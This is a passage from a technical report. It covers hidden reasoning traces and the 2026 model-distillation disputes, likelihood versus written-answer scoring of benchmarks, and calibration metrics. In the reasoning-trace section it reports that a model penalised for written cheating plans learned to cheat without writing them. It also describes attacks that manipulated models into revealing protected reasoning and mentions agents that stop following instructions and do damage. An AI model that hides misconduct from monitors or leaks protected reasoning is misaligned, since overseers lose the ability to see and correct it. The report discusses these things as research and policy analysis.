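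Providers give both commercial and safety reasons for hiding reasoning. OpenAI mentioned competitive advantage in 2024, but companies now emphasise safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading American developers set up, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safety measures. For example, a model trained on Claude's answers about computer security might learn the skills without learning to refuse to help with an attack. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart because both are reasons to hide the trace.

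OpenAI also argues that hiding the trace helps keep it useful for monitoring, because it removes pressure from customers to clean up the reasoning. Customers who read the trace would complain when it was rude, confused or at odds with the answer, and the company would be tempted to train those faults away. The model might then learn to write presentable reasoning while the computation behind the answer stayed the same. OpenAI's research in 2025 found that a model penalised for writing down plans to cheat learned to cheat without writing them down.

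R1 provides some evidence for this concern. An early version mixed languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek rewarded the model for keeping to one language to make the trace easier to read. This made its answers slightly less accurate. On the other side, Anthropic displayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning without training its tone and character as it had for the answers, and warned users that the thoughts might sound detached as a result. A company can therefore show a trace without training it to read well, if it accepts the complaints. The concern also doesn't justify withholding traces from outside researchers, who want them unaltered.

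Providers also worry that reasoning can expose harmful or private content. A model may work through dangerous details in its reasoning before it refuses a request. OpenAI gave this as a reason not to show gpt-oss's raw reasoning to the public, and advised developers to filter or summarise it first. Traces can also repeat passwords or confidential instructions from earlier in a conversation. According to Javaheri and colleagues, earlier work found that summaries keep such secrets from leaking. Anthropic says in *Preserved thinking*, a help page about its 2026 changes, that encrypted reasoning can also hold private details that customers don't see when they read a transcript. On some newer models, it therefore ties the reasoning to the customer's account, which makes those details harder to extract from a shared or leaked transcript.

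These are good reasons to remove some passages, but weaker reasons to remove the whole trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, showed all of its thinking except passages that a safety filter had flagged. The API returned those passages encrypted, in blocks that AWS lists as "redacted_thinking". Much of the private information in a trace comes from the customer's own prompt, so the customer already has it. The risk is greater when a business builds a product on the API and shows the model's reasoning directly to the public.

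OpenAI justified its longer o3-mini summaries partly on the grounds of readability. It said a processing step removed unsafe content, simplified complex ideas and translated the reasoning into the user's language. Few people want to read 10,000 tokens of false starts, but this is a reason to offer a summary alongside the trace rather than in place of it, since customers could ignore a trace they found tedious.

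### The distillation disputes of 2026

In February 2026, three American companies accused others of distilling their models. Google described one campaign that sent Gemini over 100,000 requests, and OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

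Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) gave the most detail. It accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity. The post describes this evidence but does not reproduce it.

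Reasoning was only one target of these campaigns. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to write out step-by-step reasoning for answers it had already given, and Moonshot tried in a later phase to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax, which accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, wanted Claude's coding and tool-use abilities. Much of that is visible in the model's ordinary output, which a provider can't hide from paying customers.

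The US government took the companies' side. In April the White House alleged in a memo that China was running an industrial-scale distillation campaign through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation that named six Chinese companies: the three Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

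Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It states that DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1's first release. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI offers that model for free under a permissive licence.

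China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on September 9. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said they had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025, DeepSeek had already denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models.

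Critics in the United States accept that distillation happens but dispute how serious an offence it is. *The distillation panic*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, says that distillation is standard in the industry and that using closed APIs for it has long been a grey area. Its examples are Nvidia's Nemotron models, which are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and xAI, which turned out to have distilled from OpenAI. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026), which treats Chinese distillation as a security threat, also notes that OpenAI sells customers tools for distilling its models with permission.

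In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, described the companies' complaint about distillation as a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract rather than theft. LawAI, a legal research group, points out that a distiller never obtains the model's weights or source code, and argues that copyright does not protect what it does obtain. If that is right, a provider has limited means to recover its losses in court, especially from a company in China, and has more reason to rely on technical barriers such as hiding the trace.

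OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, described a campaign, first active in early July, to extract "protected reasoning", the company's term for the hidden trace. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or reaching stored conversations.

### How providers tightened their defences

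In 2026, outsiders recovered hidden reasoning from several companies' models, and the providers blocked the methods they learned about. Some of the new defences affect ordinary customers. On Anthropic's newest models, the API rejects a request if the instructions, tools or messages sent with encrypted reasoning differ from those that produced it, unless the customer has chosen to have the reasoning removed. Anthropic acknowledges legitimate reasons to edit a conversation, such as shortening a long one, and offers its own tools for that. Removing the reasoning can raise the customer's bill, because the model may have to repeat that work.

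Anthropic introduced the rule in stages. For Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.1, it covers only accounts opened since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees most of the abuse on new accounts. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers all accounts. On four models, only the account that produced the encrypted reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it in a later request. This stops a distiller from moving its collection to a new account after a ban, but it also stops one research team from handing a conversation to another with the reasoning intact.

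Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. That estimate can only cover campaigns Anthropic can detect, so it may be too optimistic.

OpenAI reported its progress against distillation on November 20 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarises the main test, in which OpenAI attacked its own models to extract reasoning from earlier prompts. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. An automatically generated Chinese news item, DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), reports that the success rate for extracting reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, and that OpenAI has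 been banning between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation.

The drop in success rate from more than one in two to one in 500 is large, although OpenAI designed the attacks and outsiders may find better ones. But even a 0.2% success rate would yield about 32,000 traces over 16 million exchanges, the size of the campaign Anthropic described in February. The account bans are meant to stop a campaign long before that point.

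To defend against distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that providers subtly alter responses when they suspect it. Anthropic describes the signs of distillation as huge volumes of repetitive prompts concentrated on a few abilities, and a large benchmark run looks much like that. A provider that followed this advice could give an honest researcher degraded answers without telling them, and the researcher would report a score that doesn't match ordinary customers' results.

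### Whether hiding the trace prevents copying

These defences protect the exact trace, but they help much less if a distiller can do nearly as well with the answers and summaries that every customer receives. Two groups tested this in 2026 by training small models on reasoning reconstructed from those answers and summaries.

Zhang and colleagues used R1 for one experiment because its real traces are public and could serve as a standard for comparison. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On JEEBench, a set of difficult science and mathematics questions from an Indian entrance exam, Qwen scored 28.3% before training, 36.3% after training on reconstructed reasoning, and 43.7% after training on R1's real traces. The reconstructed reasoning therefore produced about half the gain that the real traces did. Llama also got nearly half the gain on MATH500, a set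 of competition problems, and on JEEBench it did about as well with reconstructed reasoning as with real traces.

When the researchers reconstructed R1's reasoning from its answers alone, without the summaries and again with help from a weak model, Qwen reached only 29.7% on JEEBench. Withholding summaries therefore makes copying harder, at least for a distiller without a strong model of its own. Anthropic's "omitted" setting doesn't provide this protection, because any customer can switch the summaries back on.

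The group then turned to GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces are hidden. The table gives the percentage of questions each student answered correctly:

| Training material | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 6.3 |
| Its summaries and answers | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
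| Reconstructed reasoning and its answers | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 |
| R1's real traces and answers | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that Llama scored 52.4% on MATH500 when trained on reconstructed reasoning, against 16.4% when trained on summaries and answers. That contrast overstates the gain, because training on the summaries left Llama far below its original score, which the reconstruction raised by about ten points. The value of the reconstruction is also in doubt because it relied on help from R1, and training the students on R1's freely available traces worked about as well without any data from OpenAI (last row).

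The test is fairer when the helper is a much weaker model. In that version, Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench with reconstructed reasoning and 19.7% with the helper's own traces, so the extra ability must have come from GPT-5.4 mini. Collecting 10,000 responses from GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28.

Training on reconstructed reasoning did not work well for programming. Llama's score on a coding benchmark fell from 13.1% before training to 10.0% afterward. Training on R1's real traces also lowered the score, to 9.8%, so the cause may be the mathematical style of the training material rather than a flaw in the reconstruction.

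Javaheri and colleagues tested how further training affects a distilled student. After a student has learned from examples, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student, real traces worked better than reconstructed ones at first. After reinforcement learning, the gap almost disappeared, and both students outperformed one not trained on the larger model's output. This held when the larger model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5 mini. The researchers had no real traces from Gemini 3.6 Flash for comparison.

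Their explanation is that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve in at least one of many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes those solutions reliable. The reasoning used for distillation doesn't have to match the hidden trace, as long as it shows approaches the student would rarely have found on its own.

OpenAI's November report suggests the opposite. According to O'Shei, OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from exact traces outperformed those that learned from summaries, even after light reinforcement learning. OpenAI uses this to argue that exact traces need special protection.

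The two results may both be correct. OpenAI's students worked on code and security, while Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, and more reinforcement learning might have closed OpenAI's gap as well. The two studies also gave the second student different material. If OpenAI trained its students directly on summaries, it compared the exact traces with a weak alternative, because Zhang and colleagues found that summaries are poor training material until someone expands them. Comparing exact and reconstructed traces on coding tasks, with a large student and full reinforcement learning, would settle most of the disagreement.

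OpenAI hid o1's reasoning trace from the start, yet DeepSeek released R1 only four months after o1 came out. Either DeepSeek worked out the method largely by itself, as it maintains, or it learned enough from the visible output of OpenAI's models. In both cases, hiding the trace did not delay a capable rival for long. It probably does make copying slower, more expensive and, in some fields, less effective, and it gives a provider more chances to detect the attempt.

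### The customers' case

Critics argue that this protection harms honest customers. O'Shei, who works on AI and robotics, argues that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an autonomous system did. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Someone who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it does damage such as deleting a database.

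Providers say that a summary gives customers what they need. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, and its progress notes let customers follow an agent between steps. This may well be enough for ordinary users, but an auditor would need the trace to check whether a summary left out something important. A summary about a quarter of the trace's length has to omit a lot, and the model that writes it can't predict which details will matter in a later investigation.

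*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes a compromise in which a small model rewrites the trace, removing the passages where the reasoning model talks to itself and reordering its intermediate conclusions. People can still follow the content, but student models of several sizes benefited less from distillation on the rewritten text. This protection may not survive further training. Javaheri and colleagues tested a related defence that deliberately distorts a model's output. When the distortion was mild enough to be at all practical, students trained on the distorted text caught up after reinforcement learning. They concluded that any defence is likely to fail if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

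They recommend looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of degrading each response, although they concede that this is difficult when a distiller spreads its work over thousands of accounts. This defence would let providers show traces to customers they have reason to trust. The providers' case against showing traces is strongest for coding and security agents, where OpenAI found that exact traces are more useful to a copier than summaries. Those agents can also do the most damage when they go wrong, and their owners have the most use for a full record.

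## Scoring multiple-choice questions by likelihood

Researchers test base models mostly with multiple-choice questions. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions, so it may not answer a question. Likelihood scoring avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options, without asking it to write an answer. The same tests later became standard for chat models, most of which no longer return the probabilities that the method needs.

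### How the harness scores a question

EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, maintains lm-evaluation-harness, a free program that runs hundreds of tests. As EleutherAI's *Custom Model Backend* explains, the harness makes three kinds of request:

| Request | What the harness sends | What it needs back |
|---|---|---|
| loglikelihood | A context and a continuation | The continuation's total log-probability, and whether the model would have written it by always taking the likeliest token |
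| loglikelihood_rolling | A whole text | The text's total log-probability, used for perplexity |
| generate_until | A prompt and a stopping rule | Text that the model writes |

EleutherAI's *lm base class* advises people who write tests to use loglikelihood whenever possible. For a multiple-choice question, the harness sends one such request per option, with the question as the context and the option as the continuation. The model processes both together, and the harness adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens:

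$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \log P(t_{i,j} \mid q, t_{i,1}, \dots, t_{i,j-1})$$

Here *q* is the question, *t*ᵢⱼ is the *j*-th token of option *i*, and *n* is the number of tokens in that option. The harness picks the option with the highest score and checks it against the answer key.

Suppose the question is "What causes the seasons on Earth?" and two of the options are "distance" and "Earth's tilted axis". "Distance" is a single token with a log-probability of −2.1, while "Earth's tilted axis" is four tokens with a total of −4.0. The harness picks the option with the higher total, "distance", which is wrong. Summing penalizes long options because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one.

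EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes several corrections. Two divide the score by the option's length, in tokens (*n*) or in characters or bytes (*c*). Another subtracts the log-probability that the option *a* has without the question, after a neutral prompt *u* such as "Answer:":

$$\frac{s_i}{n_i} \qquad \frac{s_i}{c_i} \qquad s_i - \log P(a_i \mid u)$$

If the two options have log-probabilities of −7.0 and −16.0 without the question, the scores are:

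| Score | "distance" | "Earth's tilted axis" | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −2.1 | −4.0 | distance |
| Per token | −2.1 | −1.0 | Earth's tilted axis |
| Per character | −0.263 | −0.211 | Earth's tilted axis |
| Prior-corrected | 4.9 | 12.0 | Earth's tilted axis |

All three corrections flip the answer to the right one here, but they can also introduce errors. After "Earth's tilted", the word "axis" is almost certain, so a long stock phrase can get a good average whether or not it answers the question. Dividing by tokens can also give different scores to two models that assign every text the same probability but split it into tokens differently. The harness leaves out the per-token score for this reason. According to EleutherAI's *Metrics*, the harness offers the other three scores, with separate versions for characters and bytes. The prior correction requires an extra request for each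 option.

No correction works best on every test. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, compared the corrections on 15 open base models. Dividing by the number of characters gave every model its best score on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a passage continues. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the prior correction was best for every model. Answers there often contain unusual wording. For example, "Whirlpool bath" is less likely than "Bathtub" even without the question, and the prior correction subtracts that difference. *OLMES* therefore prescribes a specific correction for each test.

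### Scoring letters instead of full answers

Researchers can avoid the length problem by listing the options in the prompt, labelled A to D, and comparing only the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. Letter scoring works only if the model has learned to connect each letter with the option beside it. Gu and colleagues used MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects, to track a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B-0424, during training. Letter scoring gave random results until the model had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while full-text scoring had already shown progress.

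For strong models, letter scoring gives much higher results. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with full-text scoring. In the full-text version, the prompt doesn't list the options together, so an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense. OLMES runs both versions and reports the better result. Developers had been publishing results from both under the same benchmark name. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 78.6% on ARC-Challenge in Meta's documentation and 60.2% on a public leaderboard.

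That leaderboard belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In 2023, users noticed that its MMLU score for LLaMA-65B was far below the one Meta had published. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences between three programs for running MMLU. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM, a Stanford program, had the model write its most likely next token and checked whether it was the right letter. The harness, in its January 2023 version, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each a letter followed by the full text of its option.

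| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The choice also changed the ranking. Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B under the old harness but lost to it under the other two. The prompts differed slightly too, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap. EleutherAI later changed the harness to match the original code.

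For LLaMA-65B, the original code and HELM agreed to within 0.1 points, even though the original code compared probabilities and HELM checked a written letter. The gap of about 15 points was between two kinds of likelihood scoring, although people often cite this episode as a warning about likelihood scoring in general. A researcher who has to replace letter scoring with written answers may therefore see a smaller change in scores than one who switches to scoring the full text of each answer.

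### What a commercial API still allows

Full-text scoring needs prompt log-probabilities. Output log-probabilities can't replace them, because the customer supplies the option and the model might never write it. In the example about the seasons, the API would report the probability of "tilted" only if the model wrote "Earth's" first.

EleutherAI's *API Model Backend* warns that the harness can run likelihood and multiple-choice tasks such as MMLU only on completion endpoints, not on the chat endpoints through which companies now sell most models. The harness can still apply a chat model's prompt format through a completion endpoint, but the provider has to offer one that returns log-probabilities for the prompt. OpenAI's echo option used to return them.

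Letter scoring can work with only the top-k output log-probabilities, because each option's label is a single token and all four labels are candidates for the same position. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of whether models can find the moral of a fable, scored GPT-4o this way. The option labels were consistently among the 20 tokens OpenAI returned.

A list of five tokens is riskier because it can omit some of the answer letters. For example, it might contain "The" at 62%, "B" at 21%, "Answer" at 8%, "D" at 4% and a formatting symbol at 2%. A and C are missing, but neither can be above 2%, the lowest figure on the list, so B is still the model's choice and the question can be marked. The model's exact confidence can't be calculated, because A and C could together hold anywhere from none to all of the remaining 3%, which puts B's share of the probability on the four letters between 75% and 84%.

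If none of the four letters appears in the list, the customer can't tell which is most likely. On a model that accepts a logit bias, such as GPT-4.1, the customer can add the same large bias to all four letters, which makes the probability of every other token negligible and preserves the letters' ranking. At a temperature of zero, the model then writes the letter that was most likely before the bias. This recovers the choice but not the probabilities, because the log-probabilities OpenAI reports don't include the bias.

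A letter missing from the returned log-probabilities can also be a useful warning that the model was about to write something else. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that likelihood scoring returns an answer even then. The prompt in the study quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave almost all its probability to "A", the answer to the quoted question. The five permitted numbers had a total probability of about five trillionths, which the scoring program rescaled into a forecast.

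Averaged over three Qwen3 models, such forecasts predicted a reader's success no better than chance. They improved when the researchers supplied the start of the reply, "Out of 100 such readers, about". Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the options' raw probabilities before rescaling them, and treating a median total below one half as a warning sign. A customer with a top-k list can often approximate this check by adding up the probabilities of the options that appear on it.

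Spacing causes a smaller problem, because most models treat "B" and "B" with a space before it as different tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examined the choice between them, and Guo and colleagues report that it moved accuracy by up to 11% and changed the ranking of models.

For reasoning models, access to log-probabilities alone would not be enough. To score each option by its likelihood after the model has reasoned, a researcher would have to append it to the full reasoning trace, which most providers hide.

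### Having the model write its answer

The usual replacement for likelihood scoring is to ask the model for an answer in a fixed format and have a program extract the letter. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test of regional knowledge, lets the model reason first but requires it to put its choice inside an answer tag. It uses this method partly because several commercial models provide no log-probabilities. The paper acknowledges that the score may reflect skill at following instructions as well as regional knowledge, but treats that skill as a minimum requirement for a modern model.

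Scoring written answers requires a length limit and a rule for extracting the answer, neither of which likelihood scoring needs. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured both with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. With its reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, it used all the tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%. Hidden reasoning makes it harder to spot that the limit is too low, because the customer sees only a blank answer unless the program checks why generation stopped.

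The extraction rule mattered less, but it still changed the score by up to about 36 points. Verma applied three rules to the same replies and got scores of 90.4%, 87.9% and 54.6%. The worst rule looked for phrases and equals signs that usually mark a final answer, and often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) found similar faults in published tests of cybersecurity knowledge. One test allowed GPT-5.4 only five tokens, a limit that OpenAI's API rejects. The scoring program then searched the error messages for answer letters and gave the model a score of 0.3%. With corrected settings, GPT-5.4 scored 82.0%.

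On RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 cybersecurity questions, the three answer-extraction rules released with the test gave one small specialized model scores of 0.3%, 80.0% and 79.0% for identical replies. Across the same rules, GPT-5.4's score varied by only 0.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 0.8. The closed flagship models, which researchers can score only from written answers, follow format instructions closely enough that the choice of rule hardly matters, provided their replies are not cut off.

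### How far written answers and probabilities disagree

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most likely first letter with the written answer for six open chat models. On opinion-survey questions, the two disagreed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version. Many of the mismatches were refusals, and others were replies that began with a word such as "Sure". When the prompt contained a sample answer of "C", the 70-billion-parameter model's most likely first letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

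The first token can match an option letter without being the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply beginning "A possible answer could be C", which a first-token test would record as A. The paper's remedy is to supply the opening words of the reply, so that the next token has to be the answer.

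On MMLU, the disagreements had less effect on the overall score:

| Model | Questions with different answers | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Mixtral's accuracy was almost the same under both methods, although they gave different answers on one question in 11. For such a model, the methods are interchangeable for measuring overall accuracy, but not for studying which questions it gets wrong. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that written answers also changed less than likelihood-based ones when the questions were altered, except where the two methods already agreed.

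Sampling causes some of the disagreement between the methods. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of tests for whether models use people's correct pronouns, links the minimum disagreement to how strongly one token dominates. If a model assigns 60% probability to one pronoun and 40% to another, a probability test always records the first, but a sampled reply uses the second 40% of the time. Researchers used to remove this noise by setting the temperature to zero. With reasoning models that no longer accept a temperature setting, they have to average over several runs.

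Results from newer models show that many large gaps between letter scoring and written answers come from faulty set-ups. Verma scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Written answers gave 77.2% without worked examples in the prompt and 75.2% with five, and conventional letter scoring gave 75.8%. Letter scoring with the model's chat format gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the reply did not reliably start with the answer letter. The gap between this last method and written answers was 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B.

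Berriche and colleagues compared the two methods on eight open-weight models. They had to leave out GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose APIs did not give them the log-probabilities they needed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the four general-purpose models. MMLU-CS is a set of 100 computer-security questions from MMLU, and the last column gives the written score after the researchers had standardized the prompt, length limit and extraction:

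| Model | RedSage-Bench, likelihood | RedSage-Bench, written | MMLU-CS, likelihood | MMLU-CS, written | MMLU-CS, written, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.6 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 59.2 | 85.9 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8 | 85.1 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.7 | 25.5 | 49.0 | 36.0 | 86.0 |

Across all eight models, the median gap on RedSage-Bench was 2.8 points, but Gemma's was 40.9 and Qwen's was 26.7 in the other direction, so no fixed correction could convert one kind of score into the other. The MMLU-CS figures are uncertain by up to about 7.5 points because the test is short, but gpt-oss-20b's rise from 36% to 86% is far larger. Its likelihood score of 49% is probably low because letter scoring records the answer before the model can reason.

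### Whether chat models lose anything

Customers receive text, so a test that scores generated text is closer to real use. Such a test rightly counts a refusal against the model, and it lets a reasoning model reason before answering. The evidence above mostly supports this argument. When researchers set up both methods properly, total scores often differed by only a few points, and the largest gaps usually came from errors in the test. Losing likelihood scoring therefore matters little for measuring the accuracy of a commercial chat model.

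The loss matters more for comparisons. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of university-level mathematics, scores open-weight models by likelihood and closed ones by written answers, because the closed models' probabilities are unavailable. Any difference between the two groups therefore reflects both ability and scoring method. On RedSage-Bench, GPT-5.4 scores about 91% with written answers. Gemma 4 would be just behind that score if measured by likelihood, but 45 points behind if measured by written answers.

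Researchers can fix this by having the open chat models write their answers too. They can't do so for base models or for experimental models that have never learned to answer in a format. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a study of how to train base models, scored all 15 of its tests by likelihood. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) used likelihood wherever a test had a fixed set of answers, to separate a model's reasoning ability from its skill at following a format. Results like these can't be compared directly with those of a closed flagship model.

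Written answers also obscure progress that doesn't change the model's top choice. Suppose a new version of a model raises the probability of the correct option from 5% to 35%, while a wrong option stays at 40%. Likelihood scoring can record the improvement because the harness also reports the probability of the correct answer, but a single written answer would probably be wrong both times. Repeated sampling can reveal the change, but it costs much more, especially when each answer takes thousands of reasoning tokens.

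### Minimal pairs and surprisal

Some tests measure the probabilities themselves. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. BLiMP, a 2020 collection, contains 67,000 such pairs. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* traces the method's history, including 2024 work in which models' probabilities matched people's intuitions about grammar across a range of constructions.

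Asking a chat model which sentence is correct tests something different from comparing the probabilities it assigns to the sentences. A model might state the rule of agreement and still tend to break it when it writes, or follow the rule without being able to explain it. Hu and Levy argued in 2023 against replacing probability measurements with prompts. Wang and colleagues summarize this advice as applying to tasks that are easy to express as a direct comparison of probabilities. Grammar is such a task, but Wang and colleagues point out that broad knowledge tests and opinion surveys are not. They add that letter scoring combines a prompt with a probability measurement, which causes the mismatches they found.

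*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) tries to separate the two by turning each question and option into a plain statement and ranking the statements by likelihood. As the title indicates, the results of likelihood ranking do not change with model size in the same way as those of prompting. If so, neither method can replace the other, even for questions of fact.

Customers can still score a few minimal pairs with a top-k list. If "are" and "is" both appear among the likeliest tokens after "The keys to the cabinet", the customer can compare their probabilities. But a chat model replies to a message instead of simply continuing it, so its next token may begin a comment on the sentence. The list also omits the probabilities of the words in the rest of the sentence, which may matter when the two versions differ early on.

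Psycholinguists use a related measure called surprisal, which is a token's log-probability with the sign reversed. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, "Canberra" has a surprisal of 0.143 and "Melbourne" 4.143. Some studies have found that people read words with high surprisal more slowly, although researchers still debate how far the link holds. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* applies surprisal to rating scales. It measures the surprisal of each number from 1 to 5, takes the number with the lowest surprisal as the model's rating, and uses the spread across the five numbers as a sign of uncertainty. A top-k list would be enough for this method if it included all five numbers.

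Researchers studying reading times need the surprisal of every word in a text they have chosen, but no prompt can make a chat model report these values reliably. Sampling works poorly for the rare words that matter in these studies. A word with a surprisal of 9.2 nats would appear about once in 10,000 samples, and perhaps never with the newer Claude models.

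## Measuring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

The probabilities that likelihood scoring uses to choose between answers can also show how confident the model was in its choice. A model is calibrated if that confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence. A company that sends low-confidence answers to a human reviewer depends on the model being calibrated.

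Measuring calibration requires an answer key and a confidence figure for each answer. Researchers used to get that figure from token probabilities. Where an API no longer returns them, researchers either estimate it by asking each question many times or ask the model how confident it is.

### Two scores for calibration

The most common score is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. Suppose one bin holds 100 answers, all with 90% confidence, and 75 of them are right. The gap is 15 percentage points. ECE averages the gaps across all bins, giving more weight to fuller ones:

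$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *B* the number of bins and *n*ᵦ the number of answers in bin *b*. The other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. With two more bins, the calculation might look like this:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
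| 90% | 100 | 75 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.05. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the last. Comparing only the averages would not have revealed this, because the model's average confidence is 70% and its overall accuracy is 69%.

The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared difference between each confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

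$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

In the 90% bin, each right answer adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, for an average of 0.21. If the model had given 75% for all 100 answers, the average would have been 0.1875, the lowest possible using the same probability for every answer. Statisticians call such a score a proper scoring rule, because forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probability they actually believe.

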